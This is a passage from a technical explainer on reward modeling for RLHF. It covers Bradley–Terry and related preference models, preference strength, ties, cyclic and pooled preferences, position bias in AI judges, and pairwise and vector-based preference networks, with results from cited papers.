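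The score has a fixed unit, even though its zero is arbitrary, because each extra point of difference multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7. Doubling every score would turn a difference of 0.8 into 1.6 and raise the predicted chance of winning from 69% to 83%.

### Rankings

When a judge ranks several responses, developers can train on the whole ranking or split it into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. These pairs overlap, and mixing them into the dataset at random led to overfitting. According to Lambert, OpenAI instead put all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step and averaged their losses, which also kept prompts with longer rankings from dominating.

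Training on the whole ranking uses the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 0, the first response has a 57% chance of being picked first. The second then has a 60% chance of beating the third, so the complete ranking has a probability of 34%. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Plackett–Luce assumes that the odds between two responses stay the same regardless of which other responses are in the set. That could fail if two of the three responses are near copies and split the support of people who like that style. Lambert gives the Starling models as an early example of training with Plackett–Luce.

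### Strong and weak preferences

The ordinary loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Developers have tried at least three ways of using the difference.

Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin $m$ from the score difference, which makes the loss $-\log\sigma(d-m)$. In one version, $m$ was 3 for the strongest preferences and 0 for the weakest. This assumes that the developer knows in advance how large a score difference each verbal label represents. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3, which is equivalent to counting a strong preference up to three times. Their method, called scaled Bradley–Terry, assumes only that strong preferences should have more weight. With soft labels, the developer replaces the recorded choice with a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest, which makes the best-fitting score differences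 about 2.9 and 0.6. This treats the strength of a preference as if it were the share of people who would agree with it.

The choice of formula affects which mistakes influence training most. Suppose a judge called the chosen response much better, and the network ranks the pair correctly but scores the chosen response just 1 point higher. Wang and colleagues calculate a loss of 0.31 with the ordinary formula, 0.94 with the scaled one and 2.13 with the margin. If the network instead scores the rejected response 3 points higher, the losses are 3.05, 9.15 and 6.00. The margin produces a higher loss than scaling when the ranking is correct but the gap is small, and scaling produces a higher loss when the ranking is badly wrong.

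Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that none of these methods explains how people use a rating scale, and that developers have to pick the numbers by hand. They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Thresholds divide the range of possible score differences into intervals, one for each label from "much worse" to "much better". The judge's label is the one whose interval contains the score difference plus some random noise. Training fits the thresholds along with the scores.

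Afsharrad and colleagues' best version had the highest average in 7 of 12 tests, which combined three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. This result is good but not decisive. On one base model, soft labels beat their version by 80.7% to 76.8%. Its advantage was clearer in predicting how strong a preference was. On held-out comparisons, it came within one step of the judges' label 72.5% of the time, compared with less than half for the older methods, even after they fitted thresholds to the older methods' scores.

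Other results with margins are mixed. Xie and colleagues found that adding a margin lowered average accuracy by about a point for both of their models, while scaling made little difference. They suspect that networks overfit to noisy labels of preference strength. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains, and that no variant has become standard.

### Ties

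Many developers leave ties out of training, but a tie tells us that two scores should be close. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) notes that a large share of the pairs in Anthropic's dataset, which offered no tie option, have a preference strength near zero when ten reward models estimate it. The paper adopts an extension of Bradley–Terry from 1967 by Rao and Kupper, in which a response must be ahead by some amount $\alpha$ before people reliably notice:

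$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(y_2\succ y_1)=\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. With a difference of 0.8 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, the first response wins 57% of comparisons, the second wins 21%, and 21% are ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses the same formula in a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In this method, a recorded win widens the difference and a recorded tie shrinks it. The formula assumes that a tie means the responses are about equally good, which would be wrong if the judge clicked "tie" because of fatigue or because the responses were good in incomparable ways.

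### Regression on ratings

Developers can also ask judges to rate each response separately, say from 0 to 4, instead of comparing responses. The network then learns to predict the rating, usually by minimising the squared error. Its scores have a fixed zero and a fixed unit, so a 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt. But the method assumes that judges use the scale consistently and that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

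*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) connects the two kinds of training by proving that accurate individual scores guarantee accurate pairwise predictions. The logistic function converts a difference in scores into a probability, and its slope is never more than 1/4. If each score is within 0.2 of the true score, the difference is off by at most 0.4 and the predicted probability by at most 0.1. The reverse isn't true, because a network can predict every comparison perfectly even if its scores are shifted by arbitrary constants. The guarantee also requires the true scores to follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and a point on a rating scale may not equal a point in that formula.

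For years, nobody could fairly say which kind of training worked better, because public datasets contained either ratings or comparisons. Wang and colleagues fixed this by collecting both for the same prompts and responses. Judges rated each response, then stated which they preferred and how strongly. After removing pairs on which judges disagreed widely or averaged out to no preference, 6,766 comparisons remained for training. The team trained versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench:

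| Training method | Accuracy from the original model | Accuracy starting from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4% | – |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% | – |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from the original model differ by only 0.3 points, or about nine of the test's 2,985 comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in it, including strength of preference. Combining the two worked best. Moving the weights further in the direction they had moved during the second stage raised accuracy to 94.1%, the highest on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

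The combination probably helped because judges notice things in a direct comparison that their ratings miss. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, judges still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The second stage brought no improvement (92.9%) when the team used comparisons derived from the ratings instead of real ones. Training with Bradley–Terry first and regression second reached only 92.2%. The team attributes this to the scores that regression started from, which could be as low as −35, while the ratings ran from 0 to 4.

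We shouldn't read much into the small differences, because all of these figures come from one benchmark, and the team also used it to choose which saved version of each model to report. When they removed training prompts that overlapped with the test, the 93.7% score fell to 93.3%.

### Whether the formula is needed at all

Sun and colleagues question whether developers need Bradley–Terry. If the aim is to find the best response, a score only has to put responses in the right order. Any transformation of the score that preserves this order works just as well, even if it makes the predicted probabilities inaccurate. Predicting accurate probabilities is potentially harder than ranking, and a developer who only wants the best response may not need them.

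One alternative to Bradley–Terry is an ordinary classifier. Developers split up each comparison, label one response a winner and the other a loser, and train the classifier to predict the label from the prompt and a single response. The score is the predicted log-odds that the response is a winner. In effect, the classifier estimates how often a response would beat a randomly chosen opponent, whereas Bradley–Terry estimates how often it would beat a particular one. The classifier's scores should rank responses correctly if opponents really are random. If developers always matched strong responses with other strong ones, a good response could lose half its comparisons and look mediocre.

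Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 training runs. They used six language models and took prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Existing reward models supplied the labels, with noise added so that between 5% and 38% were wrong. They then generated 500 responses to each test prompt, used each trained model to select one, and measured that response's gold reward, the score from the reward model that the experiment treats as the truth.

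The classifiers generally chose better responses than Bradley–Terry did, although Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance also fell less as the labels got noisier. The simulated judges followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, up to a change of scale, so the classifiers' advantage can't come from a wrong formula. It probably reflects how the methods cope with limited, noisy data.

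The experiment has two limitations. It compared small networks and decision trees that used fixed features from a language model, whereas developers normally train the whole language model. Also, choosing the best of 500 responses depends only on the order of their scores, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the differences. In the earlier example with two answers about South Africa, scores of 0.4 and 1.9 led to a policy that gave the better answer 82% of the time. Doubling both scores preserves their order but raises that figure to 95%. A developer could undo the doubling by adjusting the penalty, but not a transformation that increases some differences and reduces others.

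Sun and colleagues also question comparing only responses to the same prompt. Two answers from one model are often similar in quality, which makes them hard to judge. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more, so judges should make fewer mistakes. In the simulations, training on cross-prompt comparisons gave better results, especially when the responses to each prompt were much alike. In principle, these comparisons would also fix the arbitrary constants of different prompts relative to one another. But a simulated judge compares a poem with a tax answer by subtracting their scores, and if it was trained on same-prompt comparisons, the difference partly reflects its own arbitrary constants. The experiments did not test whether people could make such judgements consistently.

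## What the score captures when people do not follow the formula

When people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, no set of scores can reproduce them, however many comparisons developers collect. Training still gives every response a score, and several recent results explain what that score captures.

### When scores can represent people's choices

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of the formula. Let $W(x,y_1,y_2)$ be the share of all comparisons in which the prompt is $x$, the winner is $y_1$ and the loser is $y_2$. With unlimited data, we would know for every pair how often each response wins:

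$$\omega(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{W(x,y_1,y_2)}{W(x,y_1,y_2)+W(x,y_2,y_1)}$$

These winning percentages exist whether the choices came from one person, a mixed crowd or an AI judge. Pukdee and colleagues treat them as the values a preference model should learn.

They prove that scores can reproduce the percentages exactly if, and only if, there is a positive function $h$ such that

$$\frac{\omega(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}{\omega(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)}=\frac{h(x,y_1)}{h(x,y_2)}$$

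for every pair that appears in the data. The left side is the odds that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, and $h$ is the strength from the Bradley–Terry model, $e^{r}$.

If people choose response A over B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and B over C 60% of the time, the formula requires them to choose A over C 69% of the time (odds of 2.25). People might instead choose A over C 95% of the time, because two small differences add up to an obvious one, or only 55% of the time. In both cases the majority still ranks the responses A, B, C, but no three scores fit all three percentages.

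The condition always holds when winners and losers come from two separate sources that respond to the prompt independently. A developer can arrange this by pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's and labelling the strong model's answer as the winner. Pukdee and colleagues show that the score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the winners' source writes the response and the probability that the losers' source does. A response that the strong model gives 3% of the time and the weak model 1% of the time scores log 3, or about 1.1. The formula fits such data perfectly, but the score only measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write the response, which may not be what people care about.

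### The fit depends on which pairs people compared

When no scores fit, training finds the closest ones. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, the expected Bradley–Terry loss equals

$$C+\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y_1,y_2\})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)\Big]$$

The constant $C$ is the part of the loss that no score can reduce. The rest is the KL divergence between the true and predicted percentages for each pair, averaged with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Pairs that people compared often therefore influence the scores heavily, and pairs they never compared have no influence.

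This can matter a lot when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The table gives the scores that training would reach with unlimited data, shifted so that the lowest is zero.

| Pairs in the data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three, but A–C a tenth as often as the others | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0 |
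| A–B and B–C only | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0 |
| B–C and A–C only | 0 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

The people and their preferences are the same in every row; only the comparison counts differ. With equal counts, the network predicts 50% for every pair, as if people had no preferences. Without the A–C pair, the network ranks A first, then B, then C, and predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, but A actually wins 40%. Without the A–B pair, the order is B, C, A.

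Exact loops like this are rare in real datasets, where most responses appear only once. But the network scores responses by their shared features, so we can think of A, B and C as types of response, such as short answers, answers with caveats and answers with many examples. A dataset that rarely compares short answers with example-heavy ones could produce the same distortion.

The fitted scores depend partly on the policy that wrote the responses. Munos and colleagues prove that when people compare random pairs of a policy's responses, the scores correctly predict how often each response beats the policy's output on average, but not necessarily how often it beats any particular response. They also prove that if the scores mispredict even one pair, some other policy that writes the same set of responses in different proportions would lead to different scores.

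Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a policy writes B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each. Few of its comparisons are between A and C, so the fitted order is A, B, C, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards A. Developers then collect new comparisons from a policy that writes A 80% of the time. B and C are now rarely compared, so the fitted order becomes C, A, B, and the policy moves towards C. The next round moves it back towards B. Collecting fresh on-policy data normally keeps a preference model accurate, but here it keeps the policy cycling through the three responses.

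Munos and colleagues conclude that developers must fully retrain a scalar reward model in each round. They expect a pairwise preference model to depend much less on the policy. They propose using one to find a Nash equilibrium, which is a policy that no other policy beats.

### Limited attention

People may break the formula simply because some differences are harder to notice than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a judge who would reach a sound verdict with enough time but examines some pairs more closely than others. The log-odds of choosing one response over another are

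$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the judge would see after full deliberation, $\beta$ is the amount of attention the pair receives, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as favouring whichever response comes first. The equation is a simplification motivated by rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of processing the information it requires.

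In this model, a 50–50 split can mean two responses are equally good or that one is much better in a way few judges notice. For example, judges might split evenly between a correct answer and a fluent one with a subtle error. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in score. Xing argues that this matters most for safety, because the worst flaws may be the hardest to see.

If every pair receives the same attention and there are no defaults, the scores are a stretched or compressed version of the true values. This may not hold when attention varies between pairs. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. In one version, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. This could happen if C gets a date wrong that B gets right and A doesn't mention, so that judges notice the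 mistake only when they compare B and C.

In each pair, most people pick the better response. But if people compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The network ranks B first and predicts that it would beat A 53% of the time. B scores higher than A because its large margin over C raises its average win rate to 64%, compared with 60% for A.

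Xing also proves that comparisons alone can't separate value, attention and defaults. For any set of values, some defaults would produce exactly the observed choices, so we can't find out which values are right by using a larger network or collecting more comparisons of the same kind. Even when judges have a default such as a consistent liking for concise answers, their choices can fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, and the scores will include that liking. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the score reflects people's considered judgement.

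Additional measurements, such as response times and eye movements, might help. The standard comparison datasets contain neither, but in a separate case study of a perceptual task, Xing finds that they can carry information that the choices lack.

### Judges who want different things

The average win rate that put B ahead of A is called the Borda count in voting theory. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a scalar reward model ranks responses by this count if data are unlimited and collectors choose pairs uniformly at random. They are mainly concerned with what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the network's input, most obviously the judge's identity.

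They illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Suppose that 80% of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to each poorer student and takes 1 point from each of the others through annoyance (invented figures), the average benefit is 1.2 points. But the mention loses 80% of the comparisons, and each comparison counts equally, however much the answer matters to the person choosing. The network therefore scores an answer that mentions the grant about 1.4 lower than one that doesn't.

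Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of the average benefits from such comparisons, however many there are. *Direct preference optimisation* has the same problem, even though it uses no separate reward model. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), it also follows the Borda count.

This isn't always a defect. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a system that gave full weight to the strongest feelings could be dangerous, since a small group with extreme preferences could dominate it. They also show that disagreement is harmless when it amounts to random variation that affects all responses alike, because the scores then rank the responses by their average values.

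Pooling can also create cycles even when each person is consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one person ranks three responses C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. In a related example, three types of people are almost equally common, and a tiny change in their proportions changes which response has the highest score. Without a KL penalty, the best policy would switch from always writing one response to always writing another.

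The Borda count also gives judges a reason to vote dishonestly. A judge who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can vote for a poor response C over B whenever the two are compared, which lowers B's average. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people who believed they were training a system did adjust their choices, overriding their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

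Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling on Anthropic's comparisons, some of which record the more helpful reply and some the less harmful one. The network's input doesn't include which criterion the judge used. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of comparison and on both together, then gave them pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts, with an accuracy of 49.5%, compared with 68.2% for the combined model.

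As a partial remedy, they trained networks to output a range of possible scores for each response, with a wider range when the two criteria conflicted. When they judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range, their best network preferred the harmful response only 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. The improvement came from using the low score, because the same network preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time when they used its average score.

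### Why comparisons can't identify the groups

When groups want different things, ordinary comparisons don't contain enough information for a developer to find the groups and train a separate score for each. For example, half the people in one population might rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In a second population, half might rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so the comparisons look identical. But a developer looking for a compromise would need to know that B is everyone's second choice in the first population and C is in the second.

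*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) credits Qin and colleagues with the result that identifying types of judges requires rankings of at least three responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes similar work by Chidambaram and colleagues, which also calls for richer feedback than a choice between two responses. In the example above, it would be enough to know which comparisons came from the same person. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT ranked four or more responses at a time, but training on the separate pairs discards the links between them.

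*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives three possible reasons why judges who must choose might split 50–50 on a single pair. Every judge may be choosing more or less at random. Half may firmly prefer one response and half the other. Or every judge may think the responses are tied or can't be compared, and pick one only because the form requires it. Depending on the reason, a developer might average out the random choices, personalise the system for firm preferences, or ask for more information when judges have no preference.

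Two changes to the way developers collect data would separate these cases. The first is to show the same judges the pair again. Those with firm preferences repeat their choice, while those choosing at random often switch. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by how much more often two different judges disagree than one judge switches. With two equal, firm camps, different judges disagree half the time and no judge switches. Developers could collect these repeated judgements for a small sample of the pairs. The second change is to let judges abstain, which reveals how many have no preference. In simulations, a rule that used only ordinary comparisons picked the right reaction about as often as chance, while a rule that used both kinds of extra data picked it reliably. The simulations used only artificial data built to match the theory.

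These results also limit what a developer can infer from a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues could trace the wide ranges to conflicting criteria because Anthropic had recorded which criterion each judge used. Without such a record, a wide range might equally come from judges guessing.

### Evidence of cycles in human judgements

It's easy to invent examples in which scores fail, but much less clear how often they fail on real text. Raheja and Pochhi state as a fact that human preferences form cycles. Munos and colleagues more cautiously note that researchers have long debated whether individuals have cyclic preferences at all. They construct their own examples of cycles, as does *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which builds test sets from UltraFeedback ratings by comparing one pair of responses on honesty, the next on helpfulness, and so on. These test sets show how a judge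 who kept changing criteria could produce a cycle, but they don't show that any judge actually does this.

The most direct evidence comes from Xing's analysis of votes from Chatbot Arena. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes, covering 74 pairs among 32 language models. Xing split the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total variation. If a single set of scores were correct, random noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, which fits the idea that people miss more when answers take effort to check.

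The formula is close to right for these votes, but not exact. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison, on a scale where always guessing 50–50 loses 1 bit. In the 60% cycle with equal counts, they lose 0.029 bits, over twenty times as much. For evenly matched models, a loss of 0.0013 bits means the predictions are off by about 2 percentage points.

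The result also doesn't show that voters prefer one model to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) explains that data can have a cyclic part and still give a consistent order. In Xing's own example, the majorities rank the three responses A, B, C even though no scores fit the percentages.

A bigger limitation is that the votes are pooled over many prompts and people to compare whole models. Pooling can create a cyclic part even if each person's choices on each prompt fit the formula, and it can hide one if cycles on different prompts cancel out. A better test would collect many judgements of the same three responses to the same prompt. The usual datasets can't provide this, because most pairs have only one judgement. InstructGPT's rankings couldn't have revealed a contractor's cyclic preferences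 either, since a ranking forces the responses into an order.

Human choices outside text evaluation suggest that pooling different people's answers is a common source of misfit. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) analysed human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. Their method estimated a mixture equivalent to about 2.6 equally common orderings, each internally consistent. But people may disagree more about whom to sacrifice than about which summary is better.

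The problem remains when AI judges replace people. Chawla and colleagues also gave choices to seven downloadable language models. In nearly all cases, the models' inconsistencies were too large to be random noise around a single ordering, even when the prompt wording and the order of the options stayed fixed. The paper also cites Xu and colleagues, who found that AI judges' choices can fail to fit any single ordering. The labels used to train a preference model may therefore contain cycles even when they all come from one AI judge.

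On this evidence, cycles alone look like a modest source of error for human judgements of text, though nobody has measured them well. Pooling has a clearer practical effect. In the jailbreak experiment, combining two criteria made the reward model choose harmful responses about seven times as often as the harmlessness model did. The problem in the Pell Grant example arises without a cycle.

### Training people to choose as the formula assumes

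When people's choices do not fit the formula, developers usually change the formula, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose. They studied tasks that involve a series of actions, such as driving a vehicle that loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. People compare two short stretches of driving. Developers usually assume that people prefer the stretch that earns more points, but people may prefer the one with better decisions, even if it has earned less so far. If a network is trained on the wrong assumption about how people choose, it will learn the wrong reward.

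Researchers tested three ways to get people's choices to follow the rule a preference model assumes, each in a separate experiment. Showing people the number that the rule depends on, such as the points earned in each stretch, made their choices follow it closely. Teaching people to apply the rule themselves also worked, but when they had to apply it to a new task, the training failed for one of the rules, possibly because it was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question helped for some rules and settings but not others.

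This works less well for chatbots. Showing people the numbers requires knowing the true reward, and if developers knew that, they wouldn't need a preference model. A single response also has no series of moves to add up, so the rules that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested mostly give the same answer. The nearest equivalent for text is to give judges detailed instructions, or have them discuss hard cases, which raised agreement sharply among the researchers on OpenAI's summarisation project. This could reduce the differences in what judges notice and which criteria they use, which make their choices hard for a model to fit, but it also makes the data reflect the views of whoever writes the instructions. Training people in how to choose also can't make them want the same things. Even if the three people in the example from Munos and colleagues each followed the formula almost perfectly,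 their pooled choices would still form a cycle.

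## Networks that compare two responses directly

A pairwise preference model can represent the cycles that scalar scores can't, because it can assign any probability to any pair of responses. But it lacks some useful properties that scalar models have automatically.

### How the network makes a comparison

Munos and colleagues build their pairwise model from an ordinary language model. They put a Reddit post and two summaries of it into one prompt, which asks the model to output 1 or 2 to indicate the better summary. A language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The researchers take the logit of one arbitrarily chosen token and pass it through the logistic function to get a number between 0 and 1. Training turns this number into a prediction of how likely people are to prefer the first summary. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response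 $y_r$, the loss is

$$L=-\log P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)$$

These networks use the same cross-entropy loss as Bradley–Terry training, but they output the preference probability directly instead of computing it from two scores. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, the loss for that pair is lowest when the output is 0.7. The loss formula does not restrict what the network predicts for A against a third response, C.

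Munos and colleagues trained a pairwise model and a scalar model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 comparisons of summaries. On test comparisons where the human judges felt confident, the pairwise model was about 78% accurate and the scalar model about 76%.

### Order effects

If the chance that people prefer A to B is 82%, the chance that they prefer B to A must be 18%:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=1-P(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)$$

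A scalar model always meets this requirement, because swapping the responses only changes the sign of the score difference. A pairwise network may not meet it. To use invented figures, it might give the Ramaphosa answer an 82% chance of beating the Zuma answer when the Ramaphosa answer comes first, but a 70% chance when it comes second. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* attributes such discrepancies to the design of language models, which encode each token's position and process text in one direction. The network can use the first response when it processes the second, but it processes the first without information from the second.

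The order in which two responses appear can strongly affect a judge's verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four language-model judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the set-up. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict for about half. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests judges on mathematical proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. For one small theorem-proving model, the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%. Most models favoured the first proof, but GPT-4o and a few others favoured the second. Stronger models have since replaced these, so the newest judges may be more consistent.

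According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the order of the two responses matters most when they are close in quality. Responses are often this close in RLHF, where both may come from the same policy.

Developers usually start by shuffling the order of responses in the training data, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that the outputs remain highly asymmetric. They can also run the network in both orders and average the results. In the example above, 0.82 and 0.70 average to 0.76, and the two probabilities now add up to 1. Averaging doubles the computation and can't restore missing information. If a network always picks the first response, its average is 50% for every pair.

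Judges can also be trained for consistency. The survey describes judges that earn extra reward for giving the same verdict in both orders. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomises the order when collecting rewards, and its judge was stable under reordering. By contrast, the accuracy of an existing judge, RRM-7B, ranged from 29.6% to 75.8% on one test of instruction following, depending on the order. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a judge that at first favoured the second response came to pick each position about half the time during reinforcement learning. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge can favour the first response in some pairs and the second in others and still average 50%.

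### The cost of comparing many responses

To rank 16 responses, a scalar model runs 16 times, once for each response. A pairwise model runs 120 times to compare every pair, or 240 times if the developer tries each pair in both orders. In general, the scalar model needs $K$ runs for $K$ responses and the pairwise model needs $K(K-1)/2$ for one order per pair, so doubling the number of responses roughly quadruples the number of pairwise runs.

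A developer who only wants the best response can hold a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons for 16 responses. This works well if the preferences are consistent, but if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whichever response skips the first round wins.

### Giving each response a vector

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a network that avoids both the order effects and the quadratic cost. Its General Preference Model reads each response separately, as a scalar model does, but outputs a vector (a short list of numbers) instead of one score. In two dimensions, if response $i$ has the vector $(a_1,a_2)$ and response $j$ has $(b_1,b_2)$, the log-odds that people prefer $i$ to $j$ are

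$$s(i\succ j)=a_1b_2-a_2b_1$$

The product is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the two responses reverses its sign, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. Ranking 16 responses takes 16 runs of the network, followed by arithmetic that needs very little compute.

When both vectors have length 1, the product is the sine of the angle from the first to the second, measured anticlockwise. Suppose the vectors for responses A, B and C point to 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The angle from A to B is 120 degrees, and its sine is 0.87, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 0.70. The angles from B to C and from C to A are also 120 degrees, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70% of the time. A model that gives each response a single score cannot represent this cycle.

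The Bradley–Terry model is a special case. If every response's vector is $(r,1)$, where $r$ is its score, the product is the difference between the two scores. Vectors with more dimensions can represent more complicated patterns, and with enough dimensions they can reproduce any set of pairwise probabilities among a fixed number of responses. The actual network keeps its vectors at length 1, divides their dimensions into pairs, and adds up the pairs' products, each weighted by a number it computes from the prompt. Without these weights, no predicted probability could exceed 73%.

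On RewardBench, the General Preference Model raised average accuracy from 74.85% to 82.29% for a model with 2 billion parameters, and from 90.56% to 91.90% for one with 8 billion. These gains probably have little to do with cycles, since RewardBench consists of separate pairs, each with one better and one worse response. The extra dimensions may make the network easier to fit. On artificial test sets built to contain cycles, the new model scored 100%. Bradley–Terry ranks responses, so it can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, and it scored between 50% and 63%.

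The results were less clear when the researchers used the models to train policies. They ran 12 comparisons, covering two sizes of preference model, two training methods and three rounds of training. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers and preferred the policies trained with the General Preference Model in all 12. But these policies wrote longer answers, and after a standard correction for length, the policies trained with Bradley–Terry did better in 10 of the 12. Much of the apparent improvement may come from the longer answers.

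### Separating the ranking from the cycles

A network that represents preferences only by rotation cannot always represent a response that beats all the others. Suppose a fourth response, D, should beat A, B and C in the example above. In two dimensions, D beats only responses within the 180 degrees anticlockwise of it. A, B and C are spread evenly around the circle, so no position lets D beat all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that adding dimensions makes such arrangements possible, but that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is a cycle for which no additional response can beat every member.

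Their solution is to give each response both a score and a vector:

$$s(i\succ j)=\underbrace{r_i-r_j}_{\text{transitive}}+\underbrace{v_i^\top W v_j}_{\text{cyclic}}$$

The first part is Bradley–Terry, and the second is the skew-symmetric product, where the matrix $W$ specifies how to multiply the vectors. If D has a score of 3, the others have 0, and the cyclic part stays between −1 and 1, then D beats each of them at least 88% of the time, and A, B and C still form a cycle.

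Huang and colleagues tested the three designs on RewardBench 2, a harder test in which the model usually has to pick the best of four responses. They tried one version of Bradley–Terry and two versions of each of the other designs. For each design with two versions, the table gives the better result.

| Preference model | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
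| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Score plus vector | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The General Preference Model had a large advantage on the original RewardBench but has almost none here. The combined model's advantage is also modest, at about a point in each case. Some design choices that were meant to help did not do so consistently. In one version of the larger model, dropping the rule that vectors have length 1 raised accuracy from 70.67% to 71.25%, higher than any figure in the table.

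The two parts also don't separate as cleanly as the theory requires. The second part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). When the average isn't zero, some responses do better than others against a typical opponent even in the "cyclic" part. That part then contains some of the ranking, so a developer couldn't use its size to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

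### Training a policy without a score

The simplest way to train a policy with a pairwise model is to choose a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy, and reward each response by how often it would beat that opponent's responses. This reduces the pairwise model to a scalar one, and a policy that beats one opponent may still lose to another.

Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy that does as well as possible against its most dangerous opponent:

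$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

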